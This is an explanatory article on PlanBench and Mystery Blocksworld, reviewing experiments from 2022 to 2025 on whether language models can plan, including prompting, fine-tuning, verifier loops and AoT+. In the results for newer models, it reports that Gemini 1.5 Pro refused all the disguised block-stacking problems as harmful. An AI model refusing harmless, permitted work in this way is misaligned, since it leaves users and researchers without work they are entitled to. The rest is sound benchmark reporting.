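# Language Model Planning Failures That Survived Extensive Prompting

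## What are PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld?

PlanBench is a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems, that measures how well language models plan. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced the benchmark in *PlanBench* (2022). Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same domain with the ordinary words replaced by misleading ones. For example, "picks up a block" becomes "attacks an object".

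From 2022 to 2024, language models did poorly on many of the plain problems and failed nearly all the disguised ones, and many attempts at better prompting did not fix these failures. Some researchers concluded that the models could not plan, while others blamed the prompts or the test. Newer models, which produce long reasoning before they answer, now solve far harder problems of the same kind, so readers can check the earlier conclusions against later results.

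### Classical planning

The problems in PlanBench belong to classical planning, the simplest branch of automated planning. The planner knows the starting state completely, the effects of every action are certain, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into a goal state.

A classical planning problem has three parts: a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false (for instance "B is on A" or "the hand is empty") and the available actions. A state settles which of those facts are true, so one can write it down simply as the set of true facts. Each action *a* comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all be true before anyone can carry it out. Its add effects, add(*a*), become true afterwards, and its delete effects, del(*a*), become false. If all of pre(*a*) holds in a state *s*, the action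 is legal there and leads to the state

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words: strike out the deleted facts, put in the added ones, and leave everything else as it was.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is legal in the state the previous action left and every fact in the goal is true at the end. A valid plan need not be the shortest. Where actions have costs, an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost.

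Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) published *PDDL*, the manual for a planning competition that year, hoping a shared notation would encourage people to test planners on standard problems. A PDDL domain defines each action once, using variables in place of specific objects. A separate problem description gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. One Blocksworld domain therefore works for any number of block puzzles.

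The definition of a valid plan is exact, so a program can apply it. PlanBench uses the plan validator VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which takes the domain, the problem and a proposed plan, and runs the plan from the initial state. For each action, VAL checks the preconditions and works out the next state. It then compares the final state with the goal. A plan fails if an action's preconditions don't hold when its turn comes, or if every action is legal but the final state doesn't meet the goal. In both cases, VAL can name the missing facts.

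Such a tool needs prior agreement on what the notation means. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, credited the third International Planning Competition with establishing that agreement for a later version of PDDL. A validator could also contain a bug. To address this for a fragment of PDDL, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) wrote a validator and proved it correct in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their validator was competitive with VAL in speed.

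Automatic checking matters here because people judge plans leniently. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed to earlier work in which models planned weddings, menus or kitchen chores. Nobody had specified which actions were possible, and human readers tended to accept a plausible plan even if it could not be carried out.

### A worked example

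Blocksworld has four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty |
| put down X | hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds X |
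| unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |
| stack X on Y | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear |

Suppose that block B is on block A, and that A and C are on the table. The goal is to have A on C. Where B ends up does not matter, since the goal does not mention it. Four actions are enough:

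| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | B is on A; A and C are on the table; B and C are clear; hand is empty |
| 1 | unstack B from A | hand holds B; A and C are on the table; A and C are clear |
| 2 | put down B | A, B and C are on the table; A, B and C are clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | pick up A | hand holds A; B and C are on the table; B and C are clear |
| 4 | stack A on C | A is on C; B and C are on the table; A and B are clear; hand is empty |

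Each action's preconditions are true in the row above it, and "A is on C" is true in the last row, so the plan is valid.

Two wrong plans show why the problem is difficult. The obvious one, picking up A and stacking it on C, fails immediately because B is on top of A. A subtler one is to unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on C. The first three actions are legal, but the fourth is not, because B is now on top of C. The planner has to move B off A and put it somewhere that won't be needed two steps later. Longer Blocksworld problems involve many such choices, and a bad early choice can rule out an action needed much later.

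### The same problem in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but changes the vocabulary. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The facts also have new names. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a block in the hand has "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The goal is now that A craves C, and the plan is as follows.

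| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | B craves A; planet A, C; province B, C; harmony |
| 1 | feast B from A | pain B; planet A, C; province A, C |
| 2 | succumb B | planet A, B, C; province A, B, C; harmony |
| 3 | attack A | pain A; planet B, C; province B, C |
| 4 | overcome A from C | A craves C; planet B, C; province A, B; harmony |

The prompt gives all the rules in the new vocabulary, so a reader needs no knowledge of blocks to solve the problem. For example, "attack" requires province, planet and harmony, removes all three, and brings about pain.

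Planning software works equally well on both versions because it uses names only to tell whether two symbols are the same. It looks for "clear B" among the true facts the same way it looks for "province B". If every name changes consistently and no two things end up sharing one, the problem keeps the same number of states and the same legal moves between them. Replacing the names in a valid plan for one version then gives a valid plan for the other. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner, on 600 problems in plain form, with misleading words and with random strings. The planner solved all 600 each time, averaging 0.265 seconds per problem.

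Valmeekam and colleagues traced the idea of a disguised domain to Drew McDermott, who included such domains in the first planning competition in 1998 to check that the entrants were domain-independent. A domain-independent planner works from the description it receives, not from knowledge its programmers built in about trucks or blocks. Five systems competed that June, according to McDermott's *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (2000). ICAPS's competition page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, lists two disguised domains, Mystery and Mprime. Both were logistics problems under meaningless names, according to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests. Valmeekam's group at Arizona State applied McDermott's method to blocks.

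The planners in the 1998 competition did not depend on names, but they still were not strong. In the first round, 52 of the 140 problems in the main track were not solved by any entrant. A disguised domain tests only whether a planner's success depends on the vocabulary.

For language models that question has more bite, since nobody hand-codes what they know. They learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, in which people pick things up, put them down and stack them. A model might therefore get a Blocksworld plan right by leaning on what usually follows what in such text, without working through the preconditions at all. The disguise takes that help away, and PlanBench applies it in two forms:

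- The deceptive disguise uses real English words, such as "attack" and "harmony", whose usual meanings have nothing to do with the rules.
- The randomized disguise uses strings of letters and digits, so that "pick up" becomes a sixteen-character string beginning "1jpk". These names carry no meaning that could help or mislead.

Whether either form also adds a burden that has little to do with planning is a matter of dispute.

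### What PlanBench contains

In an early version of Valmeekam and colleagues' study, the benchmark had seven types of task and one domain, Blocksworld. The fuller version has eight types of task and adds Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. Including the disguised versions, it has about 26,250 prompts.

Only two of the eight task types ask for a plan from scratch. In plan generation any valid plan counts; in cost-optimal planning the plan must also be as cheap as possible. The other six test related skills:

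- judging whether a given plan is valid and, if it is not, naming a missing precondition or an unmet goal;
- predicting the state that a sequence of actions produces;
- recognizing a goal that comes back in a different form, for instance with its parts in another order;
- reusing the beginning of an earlier plan for a new goal;
- replanning after an unexpected change, such as a held block landing on some other stack;
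- extending a pattern from example plans to a new problem.

Most of the argument about planning has concerned plan generation, particularly on a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The Arizona State researchers repeatedly tested new models on this set from 2022 onwards. The problems are small enough for a conventional program to search every possibility. Five labelled blocks can form only 501 different arrangements of stacks, not counting states where the hand is holding a block.

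A generator produces each problem at random in PDDL. Fast Downward supplies reference plans, and a translator turns the PDDL into English using a fixed sentence template for each fact and action. The prompt begins with the rules of the domain. A "one-shot" prompt then shows one solved example before the new problem, while a "zero-shot" prompt omits the example. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave models the raw PDDL, with and without an example, which makes four basic combinations. When a model answers in English, software translates the answer into PDDL and passes it to VAL.

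The plan generation task checks only whether a plan is valid, so a plan with unnecessary steps still counts as a success. In one sample problem, the goal was to put an orange block on a red one, with a yellow block in the way. GPT-4 moved the yellow block aside, but it also unnecessarily lifted the red block off a blue one and set it on the table. Its six-action plan passed, though four actions would have been enough.

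The program that extracts plans from responses can read an action only if it is on its own line in a recognizable form. If the program finds no plan, Valmeekam and colleagues mark the instance as wrong, whereas in the early version of the study they excluded such instances. Either choice is defensible, but under the later rule a score measures both planning and the ability to follow a format.

### Elicitation, competence and performance

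A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it is asked. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation." They may reword the prompt, add solved examples, generate several answers and keep the best, let the model use tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task).

The format of the prompt alone can make a large difference to a model's success rate. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 600 plain Blocksworld problems in English and in PDDL, with one solved example in each prompt. GPT-4 produced 206 valid plans (34.3 percent) when the problems were in English and 75 (12.5 percent) when they were in PDDL.

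It therefore helps to separate competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A model might work out a correct plan but write it in a form that the extraction program cannot read, so its performance understates its competence. Elicitation is the remedy for this. A model might also score higher than its competence warrants by reproducing the solution to a similar puzzle from its training text, and disguised vocabulary guards against that.

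Every experiment on PlanBench measures a language model's performance, but the claim that language models cannot plan is about their competence. A single success proves that some prompt works, while a failure shows only that the prompt tested did not.

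## What did researchers try before concluding that language models cannot plan?

From 2022 to 2024, the Arizona State group varied the problem notation, the examples in the prompt, the model's training and the number of attempts it got. The table gives the main results for GPT-4, the best performer in the group's 2023 experiments, and for GPT-3, the only model in those experiments that the group fine-tuned. Most of the numbers come from Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 study of planning abilities. The last three rows come from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati's *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024).

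| Method | Model | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld (misleading words) | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | GPT-4 | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 | 15 of 200 |
| English, one example | GPT-4 | 206 of 600 | 26 of 600 | 28 of 200 |
| PDDL, no example | GPT-4 | 106 of 600 | 3 of 600 | 11 of 200 |
| PDDL, one example | GPT-4 | 75 of 600 | 17 of 600 | 28 of 200 |
| Chain of thought, one example | GPT-4 | 214 of 600 | 54 of 600 | – |
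| English, one example | GPT-3 | 6 of 600 | 0 of 600 | – |
| Fine-tuning on plain problems | GPT-3 | 122 of 600 | – | – |
| Verifier feedback, up to 15 rounds, only on problems GPT-4 had already failed | GPT-4 | 41 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Verifier feedback, up to 15 rounds | GPT-4 | 87 of 100 | 8 of 100 | – |
| Same prompt up to 25 times, with a verifier | GPT-4 | 72 of 100 | 14 of 100 | – |
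| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | GPT-4 | 42 of 100 | 4 of 100 | – |

### Changing the prompt

GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain problems with every English prompt, whether or not the prompt included a solved example. It solved fewer when the problems were written in PDDL, even though PDDL removes any ambiguity in the English. On the disguised problems, adding a solved example raised the number solved from 1 to 26. When the disguise used random strings instead of misleading words, the example raised the number from 0 to 12.

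The chain-of-thought prompt was the most elaborate. It explained what makes a plan correct, then gave one solved problem with notes on the state before each action, why the action was legal there, and the state it led to. GPT-4 had to write its own plan in the same form. The prompt barely changed GPT-4's score on plain problems, which rose from 206 to 214, but it doubled the score on disguised problems, from 26 to 54 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that the method did not significantly improve performance. The resulting 9 percent on disguised problems is a poor score, but a gain of that size on 600 problems is unlikely to be chance.

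The ordinary English prompts left no room for notes of this kind. The zero-shot prompt ended with "Just give the actions in the plan." The example in the one-shot prompt went directly from the goal to a list of actions, and GPT-4 copied that layout. The first two rows of the table therefore show scores for plans that GPT-4 wrote without first writing out any reasoning.

Other models did worse. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 37 of the 600 plain problems with an example in the prompt and 8 without one, and its usual answer to a disguised problem was that no solution existed. BLOOM, an open-source model, solved 4 of 250 plain problems and none of 50 disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also retested an intermediate model, InstructGPT-3, on the problems it had solved, using a different example in the prompt. Its accuracy fell, which they took as a sign that it was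 matching patterns in the example rather than inferring the rules.

For comparison, the group gave 50 people one plain problem each, with the same rules and an example. Thirty-nine of them (78 percent) produced a valid plan, a far higher rate than GPT-4's, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The other 11 people failed at a task that the researchers called simple.

### Fine-tuning

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 800 plain Blocksworld problems with their solutions, using OpenAI's default settings, and used another 200 to monitor the training. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 separate test problems, about 20 percent.

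The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had a limited impact, though one could as easily call the result encouraging, since the same model had solved only 6 of the 600 problems with a one-shot prompt. Fine-tuning on 800 solved examples did not turn GPT-3 into a reliable planner. But the training set was small, the model was already old, and the group made a single attempt without tuning the settings, so the experiment is weak evidence about what more data or a better model would have done.

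### Feedback and repeated attempts

The largest gains came from adding a plan validator, VAL, to check GPT-4's plans. If a plan failed, a program put VAL's error message into a new prompt and asked for another plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 plain blocks problems in an average of 3.7 rounds, 35 of 50 logistics problems in an average of 3.3, and 5 of 50 disguised problems in an average of 7.

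All of these problems were ones that GPT-4 had failed with the one-shot English prompt, so one cannot set the 82 percent on plain blocks beside the 34 percent in the second row of the table. The 82 percent applies only to the failures. If GPT-4 kept its original successes and recovered 82 percent of the rest, its score on the full set would be

0.343 + 0.657 × 0.82 ≈ 0.88.

A second experiment is consistent with this estimate. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) generated 100 plain problems at random, without selecting for failure. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single prompt, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 with feedback from VAL. The same calculation for the disguised problems gives only about 14 percent.

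Feedback might help because the error messages contain useful information, or simply because the loop gives the model more guesses. Stechly and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations on 100 problems per domain. In the plain blocks domain, GPT-4 solved 40 with one attempt, 60 when it was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when it was told the first error. The researchers also sent the identical prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, and used VAL to pick out any correct plan. GPT-4 then solved 68 problems with up to 15 attempts and 72 with 25.

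Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback mattered little and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Their results on plain Blocksworld don't fit this very well, since naming the first error raised the score by 27 points. The conclusion holds up better on the disguised problems, where GPT-4 solved 10 when told only that its plan was wrong, 8 when told the first error, and 6 when told all the errors. It solved the most, 14, when given 25 attempts at the same prompt.

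GPT-4 solved a few of the disguised problems some of the time and got the great majority wrong on every attempt. Given 25 attempts per problem, it solved 14 percent of them at least once. If it had had the same 4 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, 25 independent attempts would have solved about 64 percent (1 − 0.96²⁵). Taking the most common of 15 answers, a method that needs no checker, did no better than a single attempt.

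### Newer models, same prompts

In September 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues published results for ten standard models from four companies on the same 600 problems in English. The table shows how many each model solved.

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Disguised, no example | Disguised, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
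| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 (of 500) | 2 (of 500) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no scores on the disguised problems because it refused to answer any of them, on the grounds that an answer would be harmful. None of the other nine models reached 5 percent.

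The group's best evidence was that the top score on plain problems had risen from 35 percent to 63 percent, while no model had beaten GPT-4's 26 percent on disguised problems. If the newer models had become better at planning in general, some of the improvement would probably have carried over.

The retest, however, used only two prompts, and neither included an instruction to reason. GPT-4 had already scored 9 percent with chain of thought in 2023, and it reached 10 percent when the prompt included a translation back into the language of blocks. The 5 percent ceiling therefore applies only to these two prompts. The table also shows how hard it is to guess which prompt will suit a model. Adding an example to the plain problems cut Llama 3 70B's score by almost two thirds and raised Gemini 1 Pro's from 3 to 68.

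### Attempts by other groups

The Arizona State researchers wrote PlanBench's English descriptions by hand for each domain. In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with software, released as AutoPlanBench. A language model turns each PDDL fact and action into an English phrase, and fixed rules assemble the phrases into a prompt so that no precondition or effect gets lost. This let them test GPT-4o on 13 domains, with 20 fairly small problems in each. They compared four ways of getting actions from the model and averaged the results over five runs.

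| Method | How GPT-4o chose its actions | Blocksworld (of 20) | Logistics (of 20) | All 13 domains (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | whole plan at once | 13 | 5 | 100 |
| Chain of thought | whole plan, with written thoughts between actions | 15 | 10 | 125 |
| Act | one action at a time, with a report from a simulator after each | 17 | 16 | 174 |
| ReAct | as in Act, with a written thought before each action | 18 | 19 | 194 |

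GPT-4o did far better with Act than with chain of thought. In Act, a simulator tracks the true state and reports whether each action was legal and, if not, which precondition was missing. The model can also ask for the current state, and an illegal action does not end the run. This is easier than writing a complete plan without help.

To check whether GPT-4o was just lucky, Stein and colleagues had a program choose legal actions at random. It solved only 13 of the 260 problems, so GPT-4o was clearly using the descriptions. Conventional software still did much better. FF, a planner from 2001 that accepts any valid plan, solved all 260, and even breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, solved 258. GPT-4o solved no problems in one domain, Floortile, with any method.

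Results on larger problems were uneven. Stein and colleagues scaled up four of the domains in which ReAct had done well, and it solved 66 of 80 problems. A strong optimal planner solved 58, though it had the harder task of finding the best possible plan. On 675 problems from past planning competitions, ReAct solved 179 and chain of thought solved 66. ReAct tended to solve either most of the problems in a domain or almost none.

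Scores for the same model can differ widely between studies, which limits how far a single score can be trusted. Stein and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the Arizona State group's hand-written Blocksworld descriptions, and it solved 15 of 20 problems with the Basic method. The Arizona State group had recorded 170 of 600 for GPT-4o with one example. The two tests used different selections of problems, and Stein and colleagues may have drawn easier ones. They also laid out the prompt differently and had a second language model translate the answers into PDDL, so a correct plan was less likely to fail because of its format. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed.

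GPT-4o also failed when Stein and colleagues disguised Blocksworld by renaming its facts and actions "predicate1", "action1" and so on. It solved no problems with the Basic or Act method.

In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) tested the component skills of planning. They gave seven models a state and a sequence of actions in five domains and asked for the resulting state. In a second test, the models had to pick the one legal action out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4 Turbo came first in both tests, with average scores of 69 and 71 percent, and Llama 3 70B came second with 39 and 57 percent. In a typical error, a model described a block as clear and also put another block on top of it. Mistakes like this would ruin many plans, and they are consistent with the large gain that Stein and colleagues got when a simulator tracked the state instead of the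 model.

### The approximate retrieval thesis

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, drew the general conclusion that language models do not plan. He says they perform approximate retrieval. A database returns stored records exactly, while a language model builds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, from patterns in a huge body of text. Because the model mixes its sources, the result can be new, but it can also be wrong.

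He supported the thesis with the disguised problems and with an argument about computation, which appears most clearly in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). A model spends a constant amount of time on each token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the question is. Planning can require a search that grows with the difficulty of the problem, so they conclude that such a model cannot be doing it. But a model can compute for longer on a harder problem by writing more tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompts, or training on step-by-step data, change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is true, but it narrows the argument considerably, to models that answer immediately.

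The disguised problems were the more important evidence. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in plain Blocksworld, and Kambhampati wanted to know whether it had learned to plan or was just retrieving better from more text. GPT-4's score collapsed on the disguised problems, so he attributed the improvement to retrieval. The collapse does show that GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, but it doesn't show that the model was only retrieving on the plain problems, since a weak ability to plan might also depend on them.

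Kambhampati anticipated two kinds of contrary evidence, one of which was successful fine-tuning. He called his group's own fine-tuning experiments limited and accepted that more data might well produce better plans, but said this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. By this reasoning, failure after fine-tuning counts against the model, but success doesn't count in its favor. It would be fairer to test whether the fine-tuned model could solve problems unlike its training examples.

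The other was the set of published successes in which a person reads the model's plan, points out a flaw and asks again. Kambhampati compared these to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its questioner. A person who knows the right answer can unintentionally steer the model towards it, and then the credit belongs to the person. This objection is sound, and it is why his group used VAL for feedback. He also suspected that many papers, like the earlier work on wedding plans, confused knowing what goes into a plan with putting the steps in an order that works.

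### Pairing models with verifiers

The group thought language models could still be useful for planning. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. On plain blocks, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. GPT-4's plans were often wrong but close enough to be useful. On disguised blocks this advantage disappeared, and LPG needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 from an empty one.

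Kambhampati and colleagues turned the idea into a general design, LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check hard requirements, as VAL does for PDDL, while others may judge style or preferences. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. Every plan the system outputs has passed the hard checks, so it is correct as long as those critics are. The system may never output a plan, because the model may never propose a good one. People help write the critics and specify the problem, but they take no part in the repeated prompting, to avoid the Clever Hans effect.

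Kambhampati and colleagues cited the feedback results above as evidence. They reported GPT-4's performance in Blocksworld as 82 percent without mentioning that the figure came from problems the model had already failed, so they understated how well their method worked.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) later tested the design on four travel and scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4 to 40 percent on planning trips between cities, and from 56 to 83 percent on finding meeting times. On a harder travel benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 4.4 to 25 percent. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so these results compare one attempt with up to ten attempts checked by the grader. The gains were also smaller on larger problems. Of the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o solved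 none before and 6 with the critics.

### Gaps in the record

Researchers ran many experiments, but these covered less than their number suggests. The main 2023 scores come from single runs at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next token and so gives one answer per prompt. Researchers did not try repeated sampling until 2024, and then only with GPT-4, on 100 problems per domain and with at most 25 attempts.

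The prompts in the 2023 study contained at most one solved example, which always showed a finished, correct plan. No example showed a search, in which the solver tries a move, sees that it blocks a later step, and goes back to try something else. The fine-tuning data also paired each problem with its solution and included no reasoning in between. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 only on plain problems and did not report whether the training helped with disguised ones.

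Researchers tested the combination of disguised words and written reasoning least. The 2023 study used the chain-of-thought prompt only with GPT-4, and only with the misleading words, not the random strings. The 2024 retest dropped that prompt. Stein and colleagues tried the generic names with the two methods that involve no written thoughts, but not with the two that do.

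## Did more elaborate prompting remove the failures?

Elaborate prompts removed most of the failures on plain Blocksworld, but not on disguised problems. In studies from 2024 and 2025, the share of small plain Blocksworld problems that several standard language models solved without an outside validator rose from between a third and two thirds to 80 to 90 percent. On disguised problems, the best result was 38 percent, far above the 4 percent GPT-4 had scored with an ordinary one-example prompt.

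Researchers disagreed about what the gains meant. A prompt that demonstrates how to stack blocks might help because the model can plan once someone shows it how to set out its work. Or it might help because whoever wrote the prompt has already done the planning, and the model only has to fill in the blocks' names.

### How specific must an example be?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, argued that the success of chain-of-thought prompting depends mostly on the person who writes the prompt. They wrote prompts that ranged from fully general to very narrow. A model that learns a procedure from worked examples should be able to use it on every problem the procedure covers, while one that only matches patterns will succeed only on problems that closely resemble the examples.

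The group tested the prompts on 261 problems that are among the easiest in Blocksworld. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solver finds the bottom block and adds the others one at a time, which takes 2(*n* − 1) actions for *n* blocks. The stacks had 3 to 20 blocks, so the plans took 4 to 38 actions, while the examples used stacks of only two or three blocks.

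| Prompt | What it adds to the rules and the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | the phrase "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General examples | solved Blocksworld problems, no reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | solved problems with the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
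| Universal algorithm | a method for any Blocksworld problem, with reasoning | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking examples | solved problems of the tested type, no reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | a method for the tested type only, with reasoning | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The progression proof is the chain-of-thought prompt from the group's 2023 study. The universal algorithm unstacks every block onto the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. Its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest possible ones. The stacking prompt skips the unstacking, so it works only when every block starts on the table.

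In Stechly and colleagues' results table, the universal algorithm prompt raised GPT-4's score from 3.8 to 51.3 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the stacking prompt. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the improvement to 59.3 percent. With 261 problems, and treating the scores as independent, GPT-4's eight-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors and could be luck, while Claude's is about three standard errors and probably isn't.

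The results are better explained by whether a prompt contains a method for deciding which block to move next. Both prompts that worked contain one, and none of the others do. The progression proof records every state in detail, but its notes give only the reason each action is legal, with no reason for choosing it.

Two other results support the paper's case more strongly. Chain of thought brought no meaningful improvement across the full range of problems each prompt was meant for, except when that range was narrowest. The universal algorithm may have done well on the 261 problems partly because they had nothing to dismantle and so needed only half of it. Accuracy also fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the same method works for a stack of 15 as for a stack of 3. But a model that had learned the method and made occasional slips would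 also do worse on longer plans, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models had learned nothing.

The group also tried self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins. They drew five answers per problem, but for most problems all five plans differed, so the winner was picked at random. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 40.6 to 24.5 percent, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5 to 26.4 percent. Voting is much less useful when the answer is a list of thirty actions than when it is short, such as a single number.

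### The same test outside planning

To find out whether the pattern was peculiar to planning, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three other tasks that they could make as long as they liked:

- **Coin flips.** Several people in turn flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Accuracy was 56 percent without reasoning, where guessing gives 50, and 99 percent with worked examples.
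- **Last letters.** The model must join the last letters of a series of words. Accuracy rose from 10 to 51 percent.
- **Arithmetic.** The model must simplify a nested expression in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Accuracy rose from 24 to 50 percent.

On letters and arithmetic, the benefit faded as the problems grew. Coin flipping was an exception, with GPT-4 Turbo making no mistakes up to four flips and staying above 90 percent accuracy until there were 31 flips. The authors attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which needs little more than counting.

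The researchers used the arithmetic task to look for the cause of the decline. There are only 118 one-digit calculations with one-digit answers, and five models got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers ruled out accumulating error and concluded that the model had failed to learn the procedure. That conclusion is too strong, because working out 3 + 5 on its own is easier than finding the right pair of numbers in a long expression and copying out everything else correctly, twenty times in a row.

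The results on the three tasks are also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that chain of thought depends on carefully engineered, highly specific prompts. The phrase "let's think step by step" raised GPT-4 Turbo to 96 percent on coin flips and 53 percent on letters, about as high as the handwritten examples did. Examples with incorrect reasoning did nearly as well, at 97 and 48 percent. On these tasks, the benefit came mostly from letting the model write before answering. On Blocksworld, however, "let's think step by step" had almost no effect.

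### Examples that contain a search

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, attributed the failures to the examples in the prompts. An ordinary chain-of-thought example goes straight from the start to the goal, so it never shows a bad move or how to recover from one. Their method, AoT+, extends the group's earlier Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) and has three components.

1. **Search and backtracking.** The examples include dead ends. In one of them the goal requires D on C, but B is sitting on C. The solution picks up D, notes that C is not clear, writes "Backtracking..." and starts again by unstacking B.
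2. **Random trajectories.** In AoT, a person writes the hunches that guide the search. AoT+ is meant to make this unnecessary. One takes a sequence of moves that reaches the goal and four that don't, jumps at random between pieces of them, and always finishes with the successful moves.
3. **Restating the state.** Every few moves, the example writes out where all the blocks are, for instance "A on table, B on table, D on C on table". The model can then read the current state from a nearby line instead of reconstructing it from the whole list of moves.

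The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved with each version. LLM-Modulo is the Arizona State design that returns a validator's criticisms to the model.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude | LLaMA 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35 | 34 | 43 | 25 |
| AoT | 45 | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| AoT with random trajectories | 44 | 44 | 67 | 35 |
| AoT with restated states | 84 | 73 | 84 | 80 |
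| AoT+ (both changes) | 82 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| LLM-Modulo | 82 | 48 | 19 | 34 |

GPT-4 and Claude scored above the 78 percent that people scored in the 2023 study. In Logistics, GPT-4's score rose from 14 percent with chain of thought to 80 percent with AoT+.

Nearly all of the gain over AoT came from restating the state. Random trajectories didn't help, though Sel and colleagues were surprised that they did no harm. To see why restating helped, the researchers compared the states that LLaMA 3.1 70B wrote down on 200 Logistics problems with the states its actions would have produced. Errors were much rarer with AoT+, particularly late in long solutions. This agrees with Hirsch and colleagues' finding that models often lose track of which facts are true.

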